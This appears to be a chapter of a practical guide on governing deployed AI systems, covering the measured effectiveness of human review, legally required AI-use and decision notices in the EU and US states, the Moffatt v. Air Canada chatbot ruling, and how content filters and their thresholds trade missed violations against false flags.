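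In the second study, people had more time and better tools. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to check a model's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The model was again right 75% of the time, and after their research the freelancers were right about 73% to 74% of the time. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. For example, someone who finds support for one sentence of a wrong answer may trust the rest of it more.

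Ten other freelancers did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and got 73% right on average, with individual scores from 50% to 90%. A group of ten is too small to show whether the AI helped, but the range is a reason to measure reviewers individually.

The participants in both of these papers mostly lacked expertise in what they were checking. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 consecutive choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men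 and Germans.

Professionals without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, so having a person make the final choice didn't filter out the bad advice.

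Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Despite this reluctance, the AI's biases still shifted the professionals' choices.

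In a laboratory study at the University of Washington, people's choices of whom to interview also followed the bias in AI suggestions, according to HRD's trade press report *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and their names and club memberships signalled race.

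### When review makes results worse

Automation bias and algorithm aversion call for opposite remedies, because a warning that makes reviewers more suspicious will help with one and worsen the other. A team can take both into account by counting two kinds of mistake. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the total number of errors only if:

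e × c > (1 − e) × f

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, each of the 192 participants got one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. Overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that participants replaced about 18% of the model's correct answers with wrong ones. Correcting the model raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, but overruling it when it was right lowered accuracy by about 13.

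Even 37.5% overstates the participants' ability to detect errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what they learned by probing it. The rest included mistaken clicks and lucky guesses.

The formula also shows why review gets harder as AI improves. If 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers correct 80% of those, review does more harm than good once they wrongly change more than 1.6% of the correct outputs. An organisation can weight missed errors and unnecessary overrides differently. If a clerk reviews only refused refunds, the worst result of an unnecessary override is that the shop pays a refund it didn't owe. This is a good reason to have people review only the decisions that go against customers.

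Researchers had raised these doubts before the current laws were ready. In 2022, Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't do what such policies expect of them. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and shifts the blame to the person at the end of the process. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) argued that organisations should use human oversight only where such oversight has proved effective for the case in question.

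In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone, with losses in decision-making tasks and gains in creating content. The average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. When the person was better than the AI to begin with, the combination outperformed both.

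### Experts and their own work

The case for human review is stronger when reviewers know the work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared 37 studies of people using AI advice and found conflicting results. In some, people gave up their own judgement, while in others they showed little or no automation bias. The bias tends to be weaker or absent among experts working in their own field, although results for experts are also mixed. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute part of the conflict to experiments that give people tasks without context and don't test the intended users.

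Human oversight has also sometimes worked outside the laboratory. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine, an EU politics magazine, point to drivers who took over when their automated car was getting into danger, and to British child welfare experts who corrected bad advice from an algorithm. But in the researchers' own experiment, people didn't learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked, so practice alone is not a safe substitute for expertise.

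What a reviewer knows about a case may matter as much as skill. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that people had probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Similarly, a clerk who knows that a flood closed the warehouse last week can correct a delivery promise that looks fine to everyone else. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lacked this advantage because they saw only a few facts about each applicant, and the AI had been trained on the same kinds of facts. In interviews afterwards, they said they were most useful when they could judge an applicant's particular situation.

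A hiring tool that gives the recruiter a score and a summary removes most of this advantage. The recruiter would do better with the original application, a phone number and time to call a former employer. These experiments used models from 2023 or advice researchers had made up. Today's models make fewer mistakes, so reviewers get less practice at spotting them. The remaining mistakes are probably harder to recognise too, so an organisation shouldn't assume that the catch rates in these studies apply to its product.

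### Testing the remedies

The most obvious remedy for automation bias is to ask reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's output, which also makes the bias measurable. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants estimated the share of tumour cells on 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if the first estimate was right, the AI was wrong and the second estimate was wrong too. This separates errors that the AI caused from errors that people would have made anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses the same measure.

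The 2024 study also measures how far people move towards the AI, whether or not it is right:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 55%, the pathologist's reliance on the AI is 15 / (15 + 5), or 0.75. A manager could calculate the same number for recruiters who score applications. A high value isn't necessarily bad, because the AI may have been right, so the manager needs to compare reliance on good advice with reliance on bad advice.

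Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's doesn't remove their bias towards its answer. Participants in both studies by Recchia and colleagues did this and still moved towards the model's wrong answers. In the first study, the average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. However, their first answers were barely better than guesses, so they had little reason to stick to them. An experienced recruiter has more reason to. The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes, because the recruiter has to do the whole job before the AI can help. An employer could require a first judgement on a random tenth of cases and use those to estimate how much the tool influences decisions in the rest.

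Showing reviewers the opposing case has some experimental support. Half the participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues read arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. They relied on the model less and were more accurate when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly better. The shop could do this when a missed error would be especially serious, for instance by showing the clerk the best argument for paying a refund that the assistant would refuse.

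Planted errors keep reviewers alert and also measure how many mistakes they catch. The organisation adds outputs with known mistakes to the normal queue, records who catches them, and removes any that get through before they reach a customer. Suppose a reviewer reads 180 outputs a day and 1% are wrong. They would come across fewer than two real mistakes a day on average, and nobody would know how many they missed. Four planted errors a day would add about 2% to the workload and give 80 measurements in a month of 20 working days.

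The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Going by Beck and colleagues' results, a test that planted only typing mistakes might show a catch rate of 82% for reviewers who would catch only 31% of misapplied rules. The best source of realistic errors is the list of failures from testing before release. Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when. If a secret test led to discipline, they would become suspicious of management and might reject good outputs too quickly.

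Minimum review times are a weaker remedy. A minimum of 60 seconds per application can prevent a reviewer from approving 20 in a minute, but it can't ensure that they read each one. In the emissions experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they misjudged. After Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors, slower participants were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. A cap on each reviewer's daily volume is probably more useful than a minimum time, because it stops a manager from clearing a backlog by making reviewers work faster.

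Checking every AI output is also tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses and concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops collected opinions and didn't measure which approach caught more errors, but an organisation that relies on reviewers' attention should still take boredom into account.

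Override rates are easy to track, but they don't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and each overrides 50. The first corrects 40 wrong outputs and makes 10 right ones wrong, which leaves 20 errors. The second picks 50 at random, corrects two or three and makes the rest wrong, which leaves about 95 errors. Both have an override rate of 5%. The rate is useful mainly as a warning sign. If a reviewer has overridden nothing in six months, or a team's rate halves after its workload doubles, someone should look at a sample of the decisions.

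Approval rates for AI agents have the same weakness. Many agents ask a person for permission before they run a command or send a message. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and two are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, and one who catches both has a rate of 99%. The organisation can learn more by planting a few harmful requests in a copy of the system and checking whether reviewers reject them. People are more likely to read requests when they receive fewer, so the organisation should also let the agent do harmless things without asking and use technical limits to block what it must never do.

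Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of that work, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Refund decisions are simple to assess because a second clerk can check them against the policy, but hiring decisions are harder because the employer has performance data only for the people it hired.

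### Proof before approval

The refund example at the start assumed that a clerk would catch 150 of the 200 refunds wrongly denied each month, leaving 50 customers without refunds they were owed. An approver should ask what evidence supports that 75% catch rate. If nobody has measured it, the safest assumption is that the clerk catches none, which leaves a residual risk of 200 customers a month.

The retailer can measure this before launch. It mixes 60 wrong refusals from its test results with 540 correct ones and gives them to the clerks who will do the job. The clerks use the real screen and have the same time per case as they will after launch. Suppose they catch 45 of the 60 wrong refusals.

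| Mistake behind the refusal | Planted | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong purchase date | 20 | 19 |
| Policy for a different product | 20 | 17 |
| Misread exception in the returns policy | 20 | 9 |

The clerks catch 75% of the mistakes overall, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84%. If the assistant wrongly refuses 200 refunds a month, between 32 and 74 customers would lose money despite the review. But these figures come from an artificial, equal mix of mistakes. If 70% of real mistakes are misread exceptions, 20% involve the wrong policy and 10% the wrong date, the clerks would catch only 58%, and about 84 customers would lose money. The retailer should weight the results by how often each type of mistake occurs.

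Based on this breakdown, the retailer could send every case that involves an exception to a clerk who knows the policy well, or prevent the assistant from refusing those cases. Adding a second reviewer would help less than it seems. If two people each miss 55% of misread exceptions and their misses are independent, about 30% will get past both. In practice the share will probably be higher, because both people have trouble with the same clause.

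A high pass mark needs a fairly large test. As with clean test runs, a reviewer who catches all 29 of 29 planted errors has shown a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 95% takes 59 out of 59. These numbers apply to one type of error. Reviewers also tend to do better in tests than in real work, since people concentrate when they know someone is watching and when one case in ten is wrong. The retailer should keep planting errors after launch, at a rate closer to the real one, and compare the results with those from the original test.

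The test should compare the reviewers' decisions with the AI's unreviewed outputs and with decisions that some clerks make on the same cases without AI. The first comparison shows whether the reviewers improve on the AI alone, which the participants in the studies by Recchia and colleagues did not. The second shows whether the combination is better than the old process. If the reviewers fail either comparison, the retailer shouldn't count routine review as a reduction in risk. It may still want a person to hear appeals, because customers can bring evidence that neither the assistant nor the clerk had.

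The approver should also check that the reviewer has real power to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A recruiter who is allowed to override the ranking, but must explain every override to a manager judged on hiring speed, won't do it often. The retailer can also test this by asking the clerks to stop the assistant during a trial run and timing them.

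## Telling people that AI is being used

Rejected applicants can't ask for a human review of an AI-influenced decision if they don't know that AI was used. The law therefore requires notices when someone starts talking to an AI system, before AI is used in a decision about them, and after such a decision goes against them.

| What people learn | Who must receive it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They are talking to a machine | Anyone who uses the chatbot | EU: at the first interaction at the latest |
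| AI will take part in a decision | Everyone the decision concerns, including people who will be accepted | California: when the business collects their data, or earlier. Colorado: before the tool influences the decision |
| Why the decision went against them | Colorado: everyone with a bad outcome. California: anyone who asks | Colorado: within 30 days. California: after a request |

Suppose a lender offers personal loans and small business loans. A chatbot on the lender's website answers questions, and a model scores applications. The lender automatically declines applications that score below 600, and loan officers decide the rest.

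### Talking to a machine

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to let people know they are dealing with AI. The information must be clear, accessible and available by the first interaction. A lender that buys a finished chatbot should therefore check that the provider's notice still appears after the lender adds its own branding.

Providers don't need a notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in that situation. A chat window titled "AI assistant" probably qualifies, but a phone agent with a natural voice that introduces itself as Anna does not. The exception is rarely worth relying on, because the lender avoids only a one-sentence notice and then has to argue that its customers should have noticed the AI. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating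 crime, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

In the United States, the duty depends on the state. California's 2019 bot law bans using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Maine's 2025 law covers any chatbot used in trade that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Utah requires businesses to disclose generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and requires members of licensed professions to disclose it without being asked in high-risk conversations.

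Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, have stricter rules. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours, and California requires the same for users the operator knows are minors. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act covers general-purpose conversational services for the public, according to the law firm Seyfarth, so a chatbot that only discusses loans is probably outside it.

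A lender that operates in several places can meet most of these rules with one notice at the top of the chat:

> You're chatting with an AI assistant, not a person. It can explain our loans but can't approve one. You can type "person" to reach our staff, weekdays from 8 to 6.

The notice should appear again whenever the conversation passes from a person to the AI, because a customer who has been talking to a clerk has no reason to expect the change.

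### Before a decision

Colorado's pre-use notice can be short. The text enacted by the Colorado General Assembly requires the notice to state clearly and conspicuously that the company uses an automated tool in a decision affecting the person, and to explain how to get more information. A prominent public notice or a link close to the application form is enough.

California requires much more. According to Francis and Gluck, the notice must state a specific purpose, the right to opt out or appeal, the right to ask how the tool was used, and a promise not to retaliate against anyone who uses these rights. The business must also explain which categories of personal information affect the output, how it uses the output, and how it would decide without the tool. It can put this explanation behind a link, and one notice can cover several tools.

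The lender's automatic refusals fall under these rules because no person takes part in them. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers most personal loans. Business loans are outside that federal act, so this example is for a self-employed decorator who wants to buy a van:

> Software helps us decide on business loans. It scores your application using your income, debts and repayment history. If the score is below 600, we decline the application without a person reading it. You can ask a loan officer to decide instead, which takes about five working days. We won't penalise you for asking. **Choose a loan officer** | **How the score works** | **Ask how we used my information**

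Under California's right to opt out, the lender must offer at least two ways to opt out, including an online form if it deals with customers online. It can't require an account to opt out or use a cookie banner as the opt-out method. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the lender must stop using the tool on their information within 15 business days and tell its service providers to do the same. It must then wait 12 months before asking that person to agree again.

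The 15-day limit is of little use when a model decides in two seconds. The lender should therefore put the opt-out choice above the button that submits the application, because the rules don't allow the lender to start processing after someone has opted out.

A business can offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out, but the applicant can then only challenge a decision the software has already made, not prevent it from deciding. California also exempts tools that only assess someone's ability to do a job, or only allocate work or pay, provided they don't unlawfully discriminate.

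Colorado's new act has no opt-out. The state's older privacy act lets people opt out of some automated profiling. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that companies may refuse these requests when a human is sufficiently involved in the profiling, and that the new act doesn't specify how the two laws fit together.

### After a decision goes against someone

Colorado requires notice to everyone who gets an adverse outcome, whether or not they ask for it. This includes people approved for a loan on much worse terms, if those terms could effectively keep them from taking it. Within 30 days of the decision, the lender must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to correct wrong data, request human review, and find out where the data came from and the tool's name, version and developer.

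The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would also require disclosure of the principal reasons for the outcome. A lender would have to give specific reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment", rather than refer to "internal standards or policies". If a score was a main reason, the lender would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. If the tool drew an inference, such as a guess about someone's ability to repay, the lender would have to identify it as an inference. A lender that couldn't explain how the tool influenced the decision would not comply, even if nobody understood the model.

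For a personal loan, the notice could read:

> On March 3, 2027, we declined your application for a $6,000 loan. Our software gave it a score of 560, and we automatically decline scores below 600. No loan officer read it. The main reasons were a missed credit card payment in November, reported by Example Credit Bureau, and only eight months in your current job. If either fact is wrong, you can correct it. You can also ask a loan officer to reconsider. **Correct a fact** | **Ask for a review** | **See the software and data we used**

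Federal credit law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Colorado accepts the federal notice if it also contains the information the state requires, so lenders need to send only one letter.

People can correct facts but not scores, predictions or opinions. If a missed payment on a loan applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can have it removed but can't demand a particular score. The lender should therefore recalculate the score after every correction, because otherwise the refusal will still be based on the error.

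Business groups object to the level of detail. Crenshaw reports that the October draft still requires companies to name each data source, including sources further up a vendor's supply chain, and wants companies to disclose categories instead, such as "public records". But an applicant can't correct a false debt at an unnamed credit bureau. Crenshaw's fallback, naming only the source that supplied the data directly, is more reasonable because it at least gives the applicant someone to contact. Crenshaw also warns that disclosing scores could help people reverse-engineer a model, but a single score reveals little about a model, and the statute already protects trade secrets and fraud controls.

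California's right of access requires the lender to explain a decision only to applicants who ask. The lender must then describe the tool's purpose and logic, the outcome, and how it used the output, including any human role. If it used the tool on someone more than four times in a year, it may give a summary instead. Applicants who overlooked the pre-use notice probably won't know that they can ask.

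### Testing the notices before launch

Notices mostly fail because people don't see them, can't understand them or can't act on them. A notice can also become false when the system changes. The lender can check for all of these problems before it approves the product.

| Problem | Example | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buried placement | A link on page 14 of the privacy policy | After people apply, ask whether software would take part |
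| Vague wording | "We may use advanced technology to improve our services" | Ask them what the software does |
| No way to act | An address for "general enquiries" | Send requests and see who answers |
| Out of date | "A loan officer reads every refusal" | Compare the notice with the system's logs |

The testers should use the real application page and shouldn't mention the notice beforehand, since people who know they are being tested on it will read it. Suppose 100 people complete the form and 80 can then explain who makes the first decision and how to reach a loan officer. The true share among all applicants is probably between 71% and 87%. If most of the other 20 thought a person reads every application, the team knows to rewrite the sentence about who makes the first decision.

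People with disabilities and people who speak little English must be able to use the notices too. Colorado's August draft refers companies to version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for accessible web pages. It also requires notices in the languages the company ordinarily uses with its customers, so a lender that advertises in Spanish can't explain its refusals only in English. At least one tester should complete the whole process with a screen reader, including the request for a review, because someone who can read the letter may still be unable to use the request form.

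Staff could test the route to a person by sending 20 requests through every channel, at different hours and in each language, and recording whether the person who answers can change the decision. Twenty successes don't rule out occasional failures, so the lender should repeat the test after launch.

The lender should also make one person responsible for updating the notice whenever the system changes. For example, if the lender lets the model make loan decisions that officers used to make, the old notice becomes false.

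### The Air Canada case

The chatbot's own statements need the same check. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot's advice about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out giving the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the discount, but the airline refused.

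Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's output, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

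The decision doesn't bind other courts or settle whether a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" would have helped the airline. But a company that relies on such a warning would have to explain why it offered answers it didn't expect customers to trust. The lender should assume it is responsible for what its chatbot promises, and include the chatbot's statements about rates and deadlines in its accuracy tests.

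### Experiments on disclosure

People who disclose using AI can be trusted less than people who don't. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports this result in all 13 of its experiments. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a company fell by 18% when it disclosed AI use in its advertising, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

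The penalty for disclosing AI use persisted across different wordings and when disclosure was mandatory. It was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute it mainly to a perceived lack of legitimacy, because people felt that using AI wasn't a proper way to do the work.

Disclosure can also reduce sales. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from people or chatbots. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as skilled staff, but disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but EU companies can't do this because they have to inform people by the first interaction. The experiment is also old, and customers who now use AI every day may react less strongly.

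Losing trust doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. One group saw a label naming an AI as the author, another saw a label naming a human expert, and a third saw no label. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but the arguments were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

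Warnings have a similar weakness. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic puzzles and estimation tasks, and tested three ways of reducing overreliance, including a disclaimer. The three methods made people follow wrong advice less often, but generally didn't make them better at deciding when to rely on the model.

None of these experiments tested a letter explaining a refused loan, which gives the reader specific facts to check and may work better than a one-line label. But their results are a good reason not to count a chatbot notice as protection against wrong answers. If 2% of the chatbot's answers about interest rates are wrong, the lender should assume that 2% will mislead customers even with a notice, unless its own tests show otherwise.

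### The incentive to stay silent

These results give companies an incentive to hide their use of AI. A lender that discloses it loses some trust, while a competitor that hides it keeps its customers until someone finds out. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party damages trust more than disclosure does, which gives companies some reason to be open, but it may not be enough. Suppose a lender would lose 2% of its customers by posting a notice, and 10% if a newspaper reported that it had hidden its use of AI. On average, it would lose fewer customers by staying silent unless the chance of such a report was above 20%.

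Legal duties to disclose reduce this problem because competitors have to disclose too. Customers may still trust lenders less on average, but no single lender is put at a disadvantage by being honest. This only works if regulators can find the companies that stay silent. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers for the notices required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools and found them at only 13. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

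Another reply is that a loss of trust isn't always a bad result. If customers would refuse to discuss their debts with a machine, the lender shouldn't get them to do so by hiding that it is one. The loss is harmful when the AI is as good as the staff and people avoid it out of habit. In that case, the lender can publish the AI's error rates or make it easy to switch to a person. It could also wait, since a loss of trust that comes from doubts about whether using AI is legitimate should shrink as the practice becomes normal, but nobody knows how long that will take.

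### Notice without a real alternative

Critics make a more basic objection, that notices don't help people who have no practical alternative. Suppose the lender's software gives a decision in two minutes and a loan officer takes six weeks. Someone who needs to repair a car to get to work will choose the software regardless of the notice. Going elsewhere won't help if every other lender uses similar software. The lender will still have a record that the customer received the notice and agreed.

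*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a broader version of this problem. A person who accepts a ranked option, or doesn't appeal, appears to have made a choice, even if they couldn't examine or question the terms. Ji argues that the harm is worst for disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted advisers and less room for mistakes. The argument is philosophical and concerns life-changing decisions such as choosing a career, so it doesn't show how often this happens with loans. But it gives a reason to treat a low opt-out rate as weak evidence that customers are content.

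The right to a review has a similar limit. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's rules, argues that people invited to appeal a decision must also be able to identify the grounds for it and investigate what may be wrong. An applicant who learns only that the lender used "credit data" can ask for a review but doesn't know what to dispute. Even a specific reason may not help if, unlike a missing payslip, it is something the applicant can't fix right away, such as too little time in the same job.

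Notices have some value even for people who never act on them. A lender may discover a bad rule while preparing its explanations, before anyone complains. Journalists and regulators can also collect these explanations and look for patterns that no single applicant could see. These benefits come much more from specific explanations after a decision than from a sentence saying that AI may be used.

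To offer a real choice, the lender has to pay for the alternative. It could promise a loan officer's answer within five working days, hire enough officers to meet that deadline, and track waiting times and approval rates for both routes. If similar applicants wait ten times as long for an officer or get worse terms, the lender should fix that route before it counts the opt-out as a safeguard.

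## Moderating what the system receives and produces

Organisations use content moderation to stop an AI system from doing things like insulting customers. They write down what the system may not accept or produce, and a content filter checks messages against those rules. A notice telling customers that they are talking to software doesn't prevent such insults.

### One message through the controls

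Suppose a customer writes to the furniture retailer's assistant: "Your driver said he would kill my dog. I want a refund." This is a legitimate complaint, but it describes a violent threat, so several controls could wrongly block it.

The retailer's content policy should settle such cases in advance. A rule against threatening someone would exclude the complaint, which a rule against "violent content" would cover. The policy should give examples of what a rule covers and what it doesn't, such as a customer who threatens a driver and one who reports a threat. It also has to assign an action to each rule, because swearing at the assistant doesn't call for the same response as threatening a driver.

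The input filter checks the message before it reaches the model. It scores the message for each type of prohibited content and compares the scores with a threshold. If the message gets through, the model may still refuse to answer, because developers train models to decline some requests.

A refusal by the model can be more useful than a block by the filter, because the model can explain the refusal and suggest where to get help. For example, someone who asks about a dangerous dose of a medicine may need an emergency number. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested input filters on medical questions and found that the quality of refusals dropped sharply, because the filters stopped harmful questions before the model could respond to their context.

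The output filter checks the draft reply, because even a harmless question can lead to a reply that contains an insult or another customer's address. The system then releases the reply, blocks it, rewrites it or escalates it to a person. Rewriting suits small problems, such as a phone number that the system can delete before it checks the reply again. In the case of the complaint about the driver, the assistant should open a refund request and escalate the complaint to a manager.

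The log should record the rule, score, threshold, filter version and action. Without the version, staff can't tell whether a rise in blocked messages came from a change in customers' behaviour or from a software update. The retailer should tell customers when the filter blocks their messages and give them a way to ask a person to review the decision. The log will contain some of the most sensitive things customers write, so the retailer should delete old entries and limit who can read it.

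### How filters work and what they cost

A team can build a filter from fixed rules, a trained classifier or a language model that applies the written policy. The delays and costs below are illustrative. They are based on a classifier that processes 200 tokens (word fragments) per message at $0.10 per million tokens, and a language model that processes 2,000 tokens per message, most of them from the policy, at $0.50 per million.

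| Filter | How it decides | Delay | Cost of a million checks | Typical mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Looks for listed words, number patterns or known images | Under a millisecond | Almost nothing | Blocks a complaint that contains "kill" |
| Trained classifier | Scores content using patterns learned from labelled examples | 20 to 100 milliseconds | $20 | Misses a kind of harm that was rare in its examples |
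| Language model with a policy | Reads the policy and the message, then gives a verdict | 0.5 to 3 seconds | $1,000 | Reads a vague rule differently from the staff |

Rules work well for text in a fixed format, such as card numbers. A language model is the easiest to change, because the team can edit its policy instead of collecting new examples and retraining a classifier. Many dedicated filters combine the language model and classifier approaches. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields, describes Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as general language models given extra training in moderation.

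Most teams don't need to run the more expensive language model on every message. If the classifier checks all one million messages and sends the language model only the 5% it can't classify with high confidence, the total cost is $70 instead of $1,000. But violations that the classifier clears with high confidence never reach the language model.

Some filters write out their reasoning before they decide, which adds delay. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) proposes a filter that compares the safe and unsafe readings internally and explains its decision only on request. Human evaluators found that the explanation preserved the reasoning for the safe reading in 89 of 100 test examples. An organisation could use these explanations to answer complaints without slowing down every message.

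Output filters cause another delay. Chatbots usually show a reply as the model writes it, so the customer starts reading within a second. If the filter has to check the complete reply first, the customer may wait six seconds. The team can set the filter to check each sentence as it appears, but the customer may then read half of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

### Choosing a threshold

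Most filters produce a score, and the team decides how high the score must be before the filter flags content. Suppose a company's assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs a month, and 1,000 of them break its policy. The filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 950 violations and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 acceptable outputs, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 flags are correct.

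Most of the flags are wrong because violations are rare. If π is the share of outputs that break the policy, c the catch rate and f the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

If half the items in a test set were violations, 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct. A vendor can truthfully quote that figure to a customer even though only 8.7% of the flags will be correct in that customer's own use.

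The company can move the threshold. The table assumes that a reviewer spends one minute on each flag.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False positive rate | Violations missed | Acceptable outputs flagged | Flags that are right | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 849 hours |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 182 hours |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% | 30 hours |

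Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 150 more violations but also flags 8,991 more acceptable outputs, or about 60 for each extra violation caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one flags 999 more acceptable outputs for each extra violation caught, which makes sense only if a missed violation is about a thousand times as bad as a wrongful flag. That could be true of sexual images of children but is clearly false of mild rudeness, so the company should set a separate threshold for each rule.

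Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate here, compared with 99.0% for the middle threshold. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of moderation models, weights the two kinds of error instead:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With the numbers above, the middle threshold is better than no filter only if λ is greater than about 10.5. A team that can't roughly estimate λ for a rule isn't ready to choose a threshold for it.

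The company could also use two thresholds, automatically blocking everything above the high one and sending outputs between the middle and high ones to reviewers. The reviewers would get 9,141 flags a month, of which only 150, or about one in 61, would be real violations. They may start dismissing flags without reading them, or automation bias may lead them to uphold wrong flags, so the company should plant known cases in this queue too. The 999 acceptable outputs above the high threshold would stay blocked unless someone complained.

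How to treat borderline content is partly a policy question. *ExpGuard* describes a filter with a defensive version, which treats content that "needs caution" as unsafe, and a permissive version, which treats it as safe. The choice changes what counts as a violation, so the company should relabel its test items before it compares the two versions' error rates.

### How accurate current filters are

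Hu compared six general-purpose language models and four dedicated filters on items from seven public test sets, about half of them harmful. Among the general models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence about the writer coming out to their parents. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, such as a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. These models are small and fairly old, but GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model that Hu included for reference, still missed 19% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

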